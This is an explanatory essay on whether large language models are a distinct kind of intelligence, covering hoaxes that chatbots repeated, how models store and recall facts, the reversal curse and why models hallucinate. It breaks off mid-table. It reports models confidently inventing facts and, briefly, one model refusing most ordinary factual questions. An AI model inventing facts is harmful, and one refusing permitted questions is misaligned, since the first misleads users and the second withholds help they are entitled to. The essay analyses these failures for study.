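# Are large language models a different kind of intelligence? Broad knowledge, gullibility and the line between fact and fiction

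## What is being claimed, and how language models are made

A large language model is a neural network that developers train first to predict text, and then to answer questions, reason through problems and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Researchers disagree about what sort of intelligence these models have, if any. Much of the disagreement arises because the models can answer questions on more subjects than any person could, yet sometimes repeat as fact things that somebody has plainly made up.

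Large AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped people solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. But AI systems have also repeated a hoax by Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC. He posted an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, citing a South Dakota contest that never happened and putting himself first. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and the AI summaries in Google Search were presenting his ranking as fact, he says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

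A medical hoax went much the same way. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania. In early 2024 they published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) about it. One of the preprints stated outright that it was made up. By April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as a rare condition and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. Some scientists also cited the fake preprints, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

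### How a model is made

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic, using adjustable numbers called weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion of them. Training sets the weights, which store whatever the model has learned.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The developers gather web pages, books, video transcripts and whatever else they can get, and feed the network passages with the next word missing. The Yale Review gives the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". The network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and should give "deserved" a high one and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program then slightly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. If the network gave that word the probability $p$, the usual penalty is $-\log p$. With natural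 logarithms, this is about 0.7 when $p$ is one half and about 4.6 when $p$ is one in a hundred. Training consists of lowering the average penalty over an enormous amount of text.

The formula has no term for truth, so an equally bad prediction gets the same penalty in a chemistry textbook as in a fantasy novel. Pretraining still rewards some sorting of texts by kind, because a network has to recognize the signs that a text is a novel to predict its next line well. A fantasy novel may well mention a dragon, for example, and probably won't have footnotes. The lack of a term for truth therefore doesn't mean that a model must blur fact and fiction. Only experiments can show how far the sorting goes.

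After pretraining, a network continues the text it is given. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on sample conversations. People then compare several answers to the same request, and developers adjust the weights to make the preferred answers more likely. In 2025 it became standard to add another stage, which rewards the model when its answers to mathematics and coding problems pass automatic checks. The researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), wrote that models trained this way develop strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations.

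Once a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, but its context changes from one exchange to the next. The context is all the text the model receives as input when it answers, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents a search tool has fetched.

A claim can reach a model through training or through context. In training, the model absorbs the claim slowly, mixed with everything else the corpus contains on the subject. This leaves a trace in the weights, often with no record of where the claim came from. *We're Summoning Ghosts, Not Building Animals* quotes Karpathy calling what remains "only a hazy recollection". A claim in the context arrives all at once and word for word, perhaps with its source attached, and does not change the weights.

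Germain's hot-dog claim almost certainly came in through context, since his page was a day old and training a large model takes far longer than that. The route is less clear for bixonimania. The chatbots repeated it within a few months of the hoax at most, which again suggests search, though Osmanovic Thunström designed the hoax partly to show how training data flows through these systems. The route matters for repairs because a company can keep a bad page out of the context without changing the model's weights. Gizmodo's *You Can Hack ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* later reported that Google's summaries and ChatGPT had both dropped Germain's title, but we can't tell from a corrected answer whether somebody improved the model, filtered the search results or fixed only the answer to that question.

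### The argument in steps

The case for a different kind of intelligence runs roughly as follows.

1. Language models have knowledge of far more subjects than any person.
2. They are credulous: they accept claims without weighing the source or the content as the evidence warrants.
3. They blur fact and fiction.
4. This combination is rare in people.
5. It arises from how developers build and train the models.
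6. So language models are a different kind of intelligence, and they will not reach general intelligence by a human-like path.

Hardly anyone disputes that language models have broad knowledge, but the evidence on their gullibility is more mixed. Two tests published two days apart in August 2026 gave opposite results. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online, and more than one repeated misinformation, even after Full Fact had published articles on the claims. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, worked with the rating company NewsGuard to write questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were better than search engines at not repeating them uncritically, but the AI summaries above search results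 did worse. One possible reason for the difference is that well-known state propaganda has already drawn many published rebuttals, while a new fake image has not.

Some of the models' failures may be closer to stubbornness than to credulity. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes chatbots that failed to update their predictions when a user showed them new evidence. If models accept an invented contest as real and also disregard a real demonstration, the fault lies in how they weigh evidence, and it can make them believe too readily or not readily enough.

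People often cite the KaBLE benchmark, which has 13,000 questions about knowledge, belief and fact, as evidence that language models blur fact and fiction. All 24 models tested systematically failed to recognise false beliefs that a speaker stated in the first person, according to Science Media Centre Spain. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) stresses the danger in medicine, where a clinician has to acknowledge what a patient wrongly believes. This is a real failing, but it is different from mistaking a novel for a news report, and the argument needs evidence about both.

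The step about people is the one writers most often assume without checking. Clearly, few adults would believe in hula-hooping traffic police because of one web page (another of Germain's inventions, which Google's summary also repeated). But the scientists who cited bixonimania had evidently not read the paper, which contained the words "made up".

*More problems of large language models* attributes the models' failures mainly to their sources of information, which it compares with the sources people learn from. If that is right, better sources and better ways of judging them might fix many of the failures, but they would not if the cause is learning by prediction.

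### Three meanings of "different kind"

The claim that large language models are "a different kind of intelligence" can mean that they have a different profile of abilities, different internal processes, or a different course of development. People switch between these meanings, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A profile is a pattern of strengths and weaknesses across tasks. In his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy describes a model as both a genius polymath and a confused schoolchild. Other writers speak of "jagged" intelligence, and Karpathy adds that human intelligence is jagged too, in its own way. An odd profile of performance doesn't show what produced it, since a human brain can also produce a very unusual one, as in savants who can name the weekday of any date but struggle with ordinary tasks.

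Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call an intelligence outwardly familiar if it acts like us, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same underlying mechanisms. An intelligence can be outwardly familiar without being inwardly familiar. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, imagine a model that has learned a general method of addition different from the one people use. Its sums would be as good as anyone's, and we might not be able to tell from the answers that its method was different. They argue that such a model would still be competent at addition because its method would work on new cases, whereas a giant table of memorised sums would fail on them.

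Evidence about how people and models reach their judgments is hard to get. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi and his colleagues asked 50 people and six models to rate the credibility of news sources and justify their ratings. Even where the ratings agreed, the people appealed to outside facts and past events, while the models' justifications reflected patterns of language, he reports in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*. This suggests that people and models judge differently, but a written justification is only indirect evidence of how either reached a judgment, and people too make up reasons after the fact. Quattrociocchi also holds that a model cannot represent truth at all, but testing that claim would require looking inside the network.

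"Development" can mean two things here. The first is how a single learner gets its abilities. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that babies learn language much faster and more efficiently than language models do. This is strong evidence that the models learn differently, but weak evidence about what the finished system can do, since a person who learned French from grammar books may end up speaking it about as well as one who grew up with it. The second is how successive models change over the years, and whether they will pass through a stage at which they resemble a typical person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect that they will not. They do not think this counts against general intelligence, which they treat as the ability to reach many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment. In their view, bizarre errors do not disprove general intelligence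 in a machine, just as optical illusions do not disprove it in people.

The debate has several main camps. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that predicting text well requires a model of the world and that networks have begun to learn one, although he also says that they generalise "dramatically worse than people". Quattrociocchi is among those who think models produce human-like answers through processes unlike human ones. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) divides this view into a series of specific differences between the two kinds of process. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see models as a strange intelligence that may still be highly general, and Karpathy's image of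 "ghosts" that imitate human writing is close to this view. Another group denies that a model is an individual mind and classes it with libraries, markets and the printing press as a technology that gives people access to what others know. Millière and Rathkopf want experiments to settle whether models have each capacity, with human cognition only as a starting point.

### What a fair comparison needs

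A fair comparison has to give people and models the same task, which is easy to get wrong. Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that people beat language models at matching a verb to its subject when nested clauses come between them. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. When he put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any that people had been tested on, as Millière and Rathkopf recount.

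Researchers sometimes disagree about which abilities a task tests. Models do well at puzzles of the form "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but worse when the experimenter shuffles the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell take the drop as evidence that models lack a general skill at analogy. Webb and colleagues reply that the shuffled version requires counting letter positions, which models did badly for reasons unrelated to analogy. Comparing the credulity of people and chatbots requires similar care about the task. Someone who finds Germain's page through a search engine can see whose website it is on. A fair comparison would give the person and the chatbot the same page, the same knowledge of where it came from and the same freedom to look further.

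Models must also be compared with how people actually perform. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns of this risk in tests of models, when critics demand near-perfect scores from the network but excuse people's mistakes. Human scores are often missing. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks that ask questions about pictures and found that 52 had no human baseline.

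Kang and colleagues then measured human performance on 960 questions. People who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards got 67% right, and 13 of 20 models beat them. People who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81%, and only 6 of the same models beat them. Human scores differed unusually widely on V\*, a benchmark that depends on fine detail. The published human score is nearly 99%, but the best human score in the new study was 61%, with only two answers to choose from. Small targets in large images may be impossible to make out on a screen of fixed size. Whether a model does better than people can therefore depend on a detail of the protocol that most reports leave out.

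Results also go out of date. The KaBLE findings come from models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation, and OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6. A test by Arena, a platform that ranks AI models, shows how much this can matter. The test has 100 nonsense questions that combine real technical terms plausibly, and three models grade whether each answer rejects the question. The rate of clear rejection ranged from 2% for GPT-4o-mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Larger models tended to do better, with large exceptions, and models often did worse when given more room to reason. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches a model to solve whatever problem it gets.

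The test is limited because Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of its three graders and Arena gives no human score. Still, the gap between 2% and 91% is hard to explain if credulity is inherent to language models. The systems at both ends learned by predicting text, so much of the gap probably comes from differences in their developers' choices.

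## How a model stores and recalls so many facts

Language models learn facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. Suppose a training passage says that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk. Before the last word, the network can use grammar and context to predict a place, probably a music venue, but it can't work out which one from a general rule. Training can reduce the prediction error on this passage only by changing the weights so that "Oasis" and "first gig" together make "Boardwalk" more probable. This change stores the fact, and training can store a false claim in the same way.

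A model learns very little from a single passage. In 2024 Hoyeon Chang and colleagues inserted passages about invented facts into a model's pretraining data and tracked how probable the right answers became. Each exposure raised the probability slightly, but part of the gain was lost as the model trained on other text. A model retains a fact if the corpus repeats it often enough for the gains to exceed what it forgets between repetitions.

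### How a question brings back a fact

A model first turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and a feed-forward step, which works on each vector separately. On the usual account, the feed-forward step acts as a memory made of keys and values:

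$$\text{output} = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\,v_i$$

Here $x$ is the incoming vector, and the keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$ are sets of weights. The product $k_i \cdot x$ is large when the vector matches a key, and $f$ shrinks poor matches to about zero. A vector that represents Oasis matches certain keys, and the step adds the corresponding values, which may encode "Manchester" or "Boardwalk". Attention carries the information gathered about the subject to the end of the question. There, the last layer converts it into probabilities for the next token.

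*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for this account. Experiments that interfere with a network's activity suggest that it stores facts mainly in the middle layers, and researchers can edit a fact by changing selected weights there. But the paper also describes another arrangement, in which the vector for each subject already contains all its facts, added together, and the feed-forward step only selects the one needed to answer the question.

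To test this, they trained one-layer networks on made-up facts, froze the feed-forward step and gave the subjects new vectors for an entirely new set of facts. The frozen step still picked out the right answers, so it can't have been a lookup table of the old facts. For $N$ subjects with $R$ facts each, their proof uses vectors of length $6R\log N + 1$, so doubling the number of subjects lengthens each vector by only a fixed amount. Total storage still grows at least in proportion to the number of subjects, because each one needs its own vector. Full-sized models may well use both arrangements, but tests on them are only preliminary so far.

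### How much the weights can hold

Researchers measure storage in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. Real knowledge is hard to count this way because a model can guess some facts from others. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing up to 20 million people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. A birth date drawn from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years has 67,200 possible values, so it takes $\log_2 67{,}200 \approx 16$ bits. The other details are drawn from 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 fields and 263 employers, which brings each biography to about 47 bits, excluding the name.

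They trained models of many sizes on these biographies and calculated the least information the weights must contain for the models to do as well as they did. This was about 2 bits per parameter (a single weight) when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. With enough exposures, the 2-bit figure held for several network designs, and it held even after each weight was rounded to 8 bits.

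Estimates of how much a model can store vary with the experiment. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how much each model helped compress them. They found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, used random three-part facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France" and found just over 2 bits per parameter in their larger tests. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 for its small models.

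| Estimate | What the models memorised | Bits per parameter | Implied capacity at 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 3.6 | 252 billion bits |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random three-part facts | 2.0–2.2 | 143–153 billion bits |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | Invented biographies | 2 | 140 billion bits |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | Invented biographies | 1 | 70 billion bits |
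| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random data | 0.8 | 55 billion bits |

The last column assumes that capacity keeps growing in proportion to size. Basareh and colleagues partly dispute this, because the number of facts a network can memorise grows exponentially with its width if you leave out the table of token vectors. But that table made up 99% of the parameters in their largest test. When they counted all the parameters, capacity levelled off at a little above 2 bits per parameter, close to what Allen-Zhu and Li had found.

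If a model can store 2 bits per parameter, one with 70 billion parameters could hold 140 billion bits, or 17.5 gigabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, so the model would have room for their facts ten times over. It might even have room for Wikipedia's exact wording. Good compression programs get English down to very roughly 6 bits per word, so the roughly 4.5 billion words in English Wikipedia in early 2024 would take up about 27 billion bits.

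That is an upper limit, and training on an ordinary corpus doesn't reach it efficiently. In one experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, seven-eighths of the training text was junk. The capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 when each useful fact appeared 100 times, but by a factor of only 1.3 when each appeared 1,000 times. Putting a marker at the start of every useful passage, much as a web page might begin with "wikipedia.org", cut the 20-fold loss to twofold, even though nobody had told the network which marker to favour. So a model that learns by prediction can use a source label, at least when the label reliably accompanies text richer in useful facts.

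Estimates also depend on what you count as an encyclopedia. A 2024 study by Lu and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters to memorise Wikidata, a huge database of facts that accompanies Wikipedia. Basareh and colleagues reply that Lu's models had too little training to store as many facts as they could hold.

The corpus is far too big to fit in the model. Morris and colleagues cite a recent model trained on 15 trillion tokens. If our 70-billion-parameter model read the same amount, it would have less than a hundredth of a bit of storage per token. It can keep the facts that recur and the general patterns of language, but it has to lose most of the rest. Morris and colleagues saw this in experiments with real text. Once the data outgrew a model's capacity, the model retained less about individual passages and got better at predicting new ones.

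### Why some facts are easier to recall than others

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked 201 models 1,311 short factual questions and looked at what made a fact easy for models to recall. For a subset of 78 questions about subjects such as places and institutions, the number of views of the subject's English Wikipedia page predicted fairly well how many models answered correctly (a correlation of 0.77).

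But fame helped the models recall some facts about a subject more than others. They gave the right name for 73% of prominent subjects but the right founding year for only 47%, compared with 30% and 26% for obscure subjects. A famous bridge appears in thousands of texts, but few of them mention when it opened. The models recalled the founding years of academic journals better than the journals' prominence would suggest, and those of towns worse, perhaps because a town's founding date tends to appear in a single section of its own page. Li concludes that each fact must itself be repeated, along with a name that the model can tell apart from others. Models recognised computer scientists with common East Asian names about half as often as those with distinctive names, even after Li allowed for citations. Since companies rarely publish their training data, Li had to infer how often facts appeared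 from stand-ins such as page views.

Variety of wording matters as well as repetition. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) wrote documents about invented events in styles such as news stories, blog posts and encyclopedia entries, and mixed them into ordinary web text. They also trained models on plain structured lists of the same events and facts. The lists were shorter, so the models went through them more times, but the lists still improved the models' answers least. A model that sees one wording repeatedly seems to learn the wording, whereas different accounts of an event share little except the facts. They caution that some of the improvement may have come from the models becoming familiar with the fictional material in general.

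A model may fail to recall a fact it has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to the missing name or date and letting it finish the sentence or answer a question. They checked whether it could recall the fact by asking four questions without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them when answering directly, and 11–12% even when they could reason first.

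The gap between stored and recalled facts comes partly from how the two were defined. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as recalled only if it passed all four. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of four questions would pass all four only 66% of the time if its errors were independent. The comparison between popular and rare facts is more convincing because it applies the same standard to both. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed. Among the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 85% of the popular ones and 63% of the rare ones. Reasoning before answering helped most with the rare facts, although these questions required no deduction. Calderon and colleagues think the extra text gives the model more cues, and compare this to a person trying to recall a name on the tip of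 their tongue.

### The reversal curse

A model that has learned a fact in one order may be unable to recall it in the other. Training on "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" makes "Boardwalk" more likely after "Oasis", but it need not make "Oasis" more likely after "Boardwalk". Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Reversal Curse* by training GPT-3 further on statements about invented celebrities, with 30 paraphrases of each statement that all kept the same order. When the description came first in training ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"), the model could give the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, accuracy was 50.0% in the training order and zero in reverse. In that reverse test, the correct name was no more probable than a random one, so the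 training had left no detectable link from description to name.

They also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when asked for the child of a parent it had named correctly, it was right only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. If the same fact was in the context, GPT-4 could easily reverse it.

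Those results are from 2023, and recent models do far better on reverse questions about real facts. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 directly recalled 83% of its stored facts when the question ran in the original order and 74% when it ran in reverse. With reasoning, the nine-point gap shrank to two. On multiple-choice versions, reverse questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. These tests differ from the experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who controlled the order in which each fact appeared in training. Many facts appear on the web in both orders, so a model that answers in both directions may simply have learned the fact twice.

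Changing the training method can also reduce the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which is trained partly by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task, while Llama, which is trained to predict the next token, scored zero. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and reported large gains. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed only the training data of a small next-token model and raised its success at reversals from near zero to 50%. Diffusion models, which can fill in words in any order, look promising too. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found no reversal curse in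 one such model at any amount of data, although *DiffER* (2026) treats the curse as a problem diffusion models still have.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, doubt that these methods teach a model that a fact holds both ways. They trained models to restore hidden words, and these models could answer reverse questions on which models with ordinary next-token training scored near zero. On invented celebrities, for example, a next-token model with this extra training reached 45%. But when they arranged the training so that the model never had to restore the name that comes first in a fact, accuracy on reverse questions fell to zero. The internal activity for a fact and for its reverse also differed about as much as the activity for two separate facts. The models seem to have stored the reverse as a second entry, though the simple tests used could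 have missed a more complicated link between the two.

Models also have to learn when not to reverse a statement. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". For example, all whales are mammals, but concluding that all mammals are whales would be a worse mistake than failing to reverse a statement that can be reversed.

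### How broad the knowledge is now

Li sorted the questions into seven levels of obscurity. At the hardest level, a model might have to name the research area and one real work of a computer scientist whose papers have only 10 to 50 citations. GPT-5.5 Pro averaged 83.4% across the seven levels, Claude Fable 5 averaged 80.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79.5%. The best models answered 22% to 28% of the hardest questions. All three companies have since released newer models.

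Li set the levels by checking which of six reference models could answer each question. Different reference models would have given different scores, so these percentages are not shares of human knowledge. Li reports no human results, but the questions cover 16 fields, from geography to the research areas of little-known academics, and it is hard to imagine anyone coming close to 80% without looking things up.

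Scores rose by about 16 points for every tenfold increase in the number of parameters. Among 100 open models released from 2023 to 2026, newer ones scored about the same as older ones of the same size. Over the same period, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about two points a month at a fixed size. Developers have evidently found ways to get more reasoning out of a given number of weights, but storing an arbitrary date still takes the same few bits. This fits the laboratory estimates of capacity well.

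A low score can also mean that a model declined to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73%. At the fifth level of difficulty, the newer model refused 85% of the questions and the older one 15%. Li counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so some of the models that refuse more often probably store more facts than their scores show.

### How people learn facts

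Children hear under 100 million words by the age of 13, according to the organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reads roughly 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many.

Yann LeCun objects that words are the wrong thing to count. By his estimate, a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. Much of that visual data is repetitive, because one moment looks like the next. Children who are blind from birth also learn to speak fluently, so sight can't explain most of the gap between people and models in how efficiently they learn language. Sight may matter more for learning how objects behave.

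Psychologists distinguish semantic memory, which holds facts, from episodic memory, which holds particular events. What a model learns in pretraining resembles semantic memory, since it usually comes with no record of its source. People forget where they learned most facts too, and some have hardly any episodic memory. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people with early damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain crucial for remembering events. They could not reliably recall what had happened to them that day, yet they had learned to speak and read, and their general knowledge was low-average to average. People can evidently learn many facts without remembering how they learned them.

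Most people, though, can sometimes check a belief by remembering where it came from, such as a friend who exaggerates. A model can do something similar only if the source is in its context or if the training text tied the source to the claim. The context serves some of the functions of episodic memory, and the reversal experiments show that models can use a fact there more flexibly than one in the weights. But the context is lost when the conversation ends, unless other software saves it.

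People learn lasting facts much faster than models do. In 1997 Lori Markson and Paul Bloom showed children and adults some odd objects during a short game and mentioned that one had been a gift from an uncle. A month later many of them, including three-year-olds, could still pick out that object. According to a widely held theory, the hippocampus records an experience immediately and then replays it to the cortex, which learns slowly. If so, the cortex learns somewhat as a model does in pretraining, where a fact may need hundreds of exposures. Ordinary models have no fast system, comparable to the hippocampus, that changes their weights.

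People are also more selective about what they retain. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, describes an experiment in which people and models rated how natural a sentence sounded after seeing a picture. The picture shifted the models' ratings in a regular way but had little effect on people's. Lappin suggests that people, with their more limited memories, have become good at filtering out information, while models retain more of what they receive. The experiment tested how models use their context, so it provides little evidence about what their weights store.

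### Hinton's argument about connections

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told MIT Technology Review that the brain has 100 trillion connections and that large language models had a trillion at most. He said that GPT-4 still held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person, and suggested that the models might have a much better learning algorithm than people do.

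The basic comparison holds up. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory experiments that an adult retains about a billion bits. A 70-billion-parameter model storing 2 bits per parameter could hold 140 times as much. A billion bits spread over the brain's 100 trillion synapses is only a hundred-thousandth of a bit per synapse, compared with the model's 2 bits per parameter. Models have grown since Hinton spoke, but the brain still has about 20 times as many connections as GPT-5.5 Pro, which Li very roughly estimates has 5 trillion parameters.

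Most synapses serve other functions, such as vision and movement, but that explains only part of the gap. If only 1% of synapses stored facts, each of those would still hold only about 1/2,000 as much as a parameter does. Synapses are precise enough to hold more. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues measured synapses in the rat hippocampus and found about 26 distinguishable sizes, enough in principle for 4.7 bits each.

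The problem is Hinton's inference from the count. At the same rough 6 bits per word as before, a hundred million words carry only about 600 million bits, so even somebody who remembered every word of their childhood would have a tiny amount of verbal knowledge per synapse. Hinton made much the same point in 2014, when he observed that the brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses and a person lives for only about $10^9$ seconds. Brains have many connections and little data, while language models have the reverse, so a method that suits one may do badly in the other.

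So counting connections supports the claim that models pack facts more densely than brains. It doesn't show that they learn better, and people need far fewer exposures to learn a new fact. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) that intelligence means doing "more with less", and that a huge stock of capabilities stored in a huge number of parameters doesn't qualify. By "less" they mean a few basic ideas that explain many things, such as the inverse square law, which applies to both gravity and electric charge. Neither bits per parameter nor the number of facts recalled can show whether a model has ideas of that kind.

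## What a model does when it lacks a fact

A model that lacks a fact often invents one. Researchers usually call this hallucination, though "confabulation", a neurological term for stating an invented detail as if it were true, fits better. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from May 2025 in which DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1. The correct date is in autumn, and most people who had never met Kalai would have said they didn't know it.

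Text prediction naturally leads a model to guess when it lacks a fact. A date nearly always follows the words "Adam Kalai was born on", so the network gives nearly all its probability to dates. If it has learned nothing about Kalai, it spreads that probability thinly, perhaps 1/365 for each day. A program then picks one. The thin spread showed uncertainty, but the reader sees only the chosen date, in the same wording as a date that appeared a thousand times in the training text. That text has few examples of saying "I don't know", because people who don't know somebody's birthday seldom write about it.

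### Why rare facts lead to errors

Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained text predictor will make errors even if every statement in its training text is true. Their proof starts from the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. Half of the test statements are true and come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are drawn at random from a set of $E$ plausible falsehoods. The model serves as a classifier that labels a statement true if the model gives it a probability above $1/E$. If the classifier labels a fraction $f$ of the falsehoods true and a fraction $g$ of the truths false, its error rate is $(f+g)/2$.

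Each falsehood that passes has a probability above $1/E$, so together these falsehoods take up at least $f$ of what the model would generate. The rejected truths make up a share $g$ of real text. If the model is calibrated, which here means that it gives low-probability statements the same total share as they have in real text, it will also generate statements from below the threshold about $g$ of the time. There are too few true statements to fill that share at such low probabilities, so nearly all of it must consist of falsehoods. Adding the two parts gives

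$$\text{rate of generated errors} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{error rate of the judge} \;-\; \text{small terms}$$

The small terms are any miscalibration and the ratio of true statements to false ones. Pretraining tends to remove this kind of miscalibration, because a consistently overconfident or underconfident model could lower its average penalty just by rescaling its probabilities.

Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling has patterns they can learn, but birthdays have no such patterns. If a person never appears in the training text, a model can do no better than chance at recognizing their birthday, and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. To estimate how often such people will come up, Kalai and colleagues use a method due to Alan Turing, in which the chance that the next item is new roughly equals the share of items seen exactly once so far. If 20% of the birthdays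 in the training text appear only once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. With a billion training examples, the theorem's correction terms lower this minimum by only about one percentage point.

The model may have learned those birthdays that appeared only once. They are used only to estimate how many others it never saw. Real models should do worse than the bound because a model usually needs many exposures to retain a fact, as the experiments on memory showed. The bound also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as those people appear in the training text, which is hardly true of chatbot users.

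The theorem doesn't cover systems that aren't calibrated to ordinary text. For example, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a question-and-answer database joined to a calculator would never confabulate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. The theory also has little to do with truth. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in an earlier version, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is whatever the source documents can contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a true one. And some errors have nothing to do with rare facts. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it receives tokens and not single letters. R1, a related model trained to reason, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

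### What a test rewards

Post-training teaches models to admit ignorance to some extent, but Kalai and colleagues think that tests limit how well this works. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that abstains when unsure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they surveyed gave no credit for abstaining.

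They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $t/(1-t)$ points, and "I don't know" earns 0. A model that has a probability $p$ of being right can then expect

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering. This is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.75, for example, a mistake costs 3 points (the paper misprints this as 2). Someone who is 80% sure can expect $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points and should answer, while someone who is 60% sure can expect to lose 0.6 points and should abstain.

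| Chance of being right | No penalty ($t=0$) | Penalty 1 ($t=0.5$) | Penalty 3 ($t=0.75$) | Penalty 9 ($t=0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
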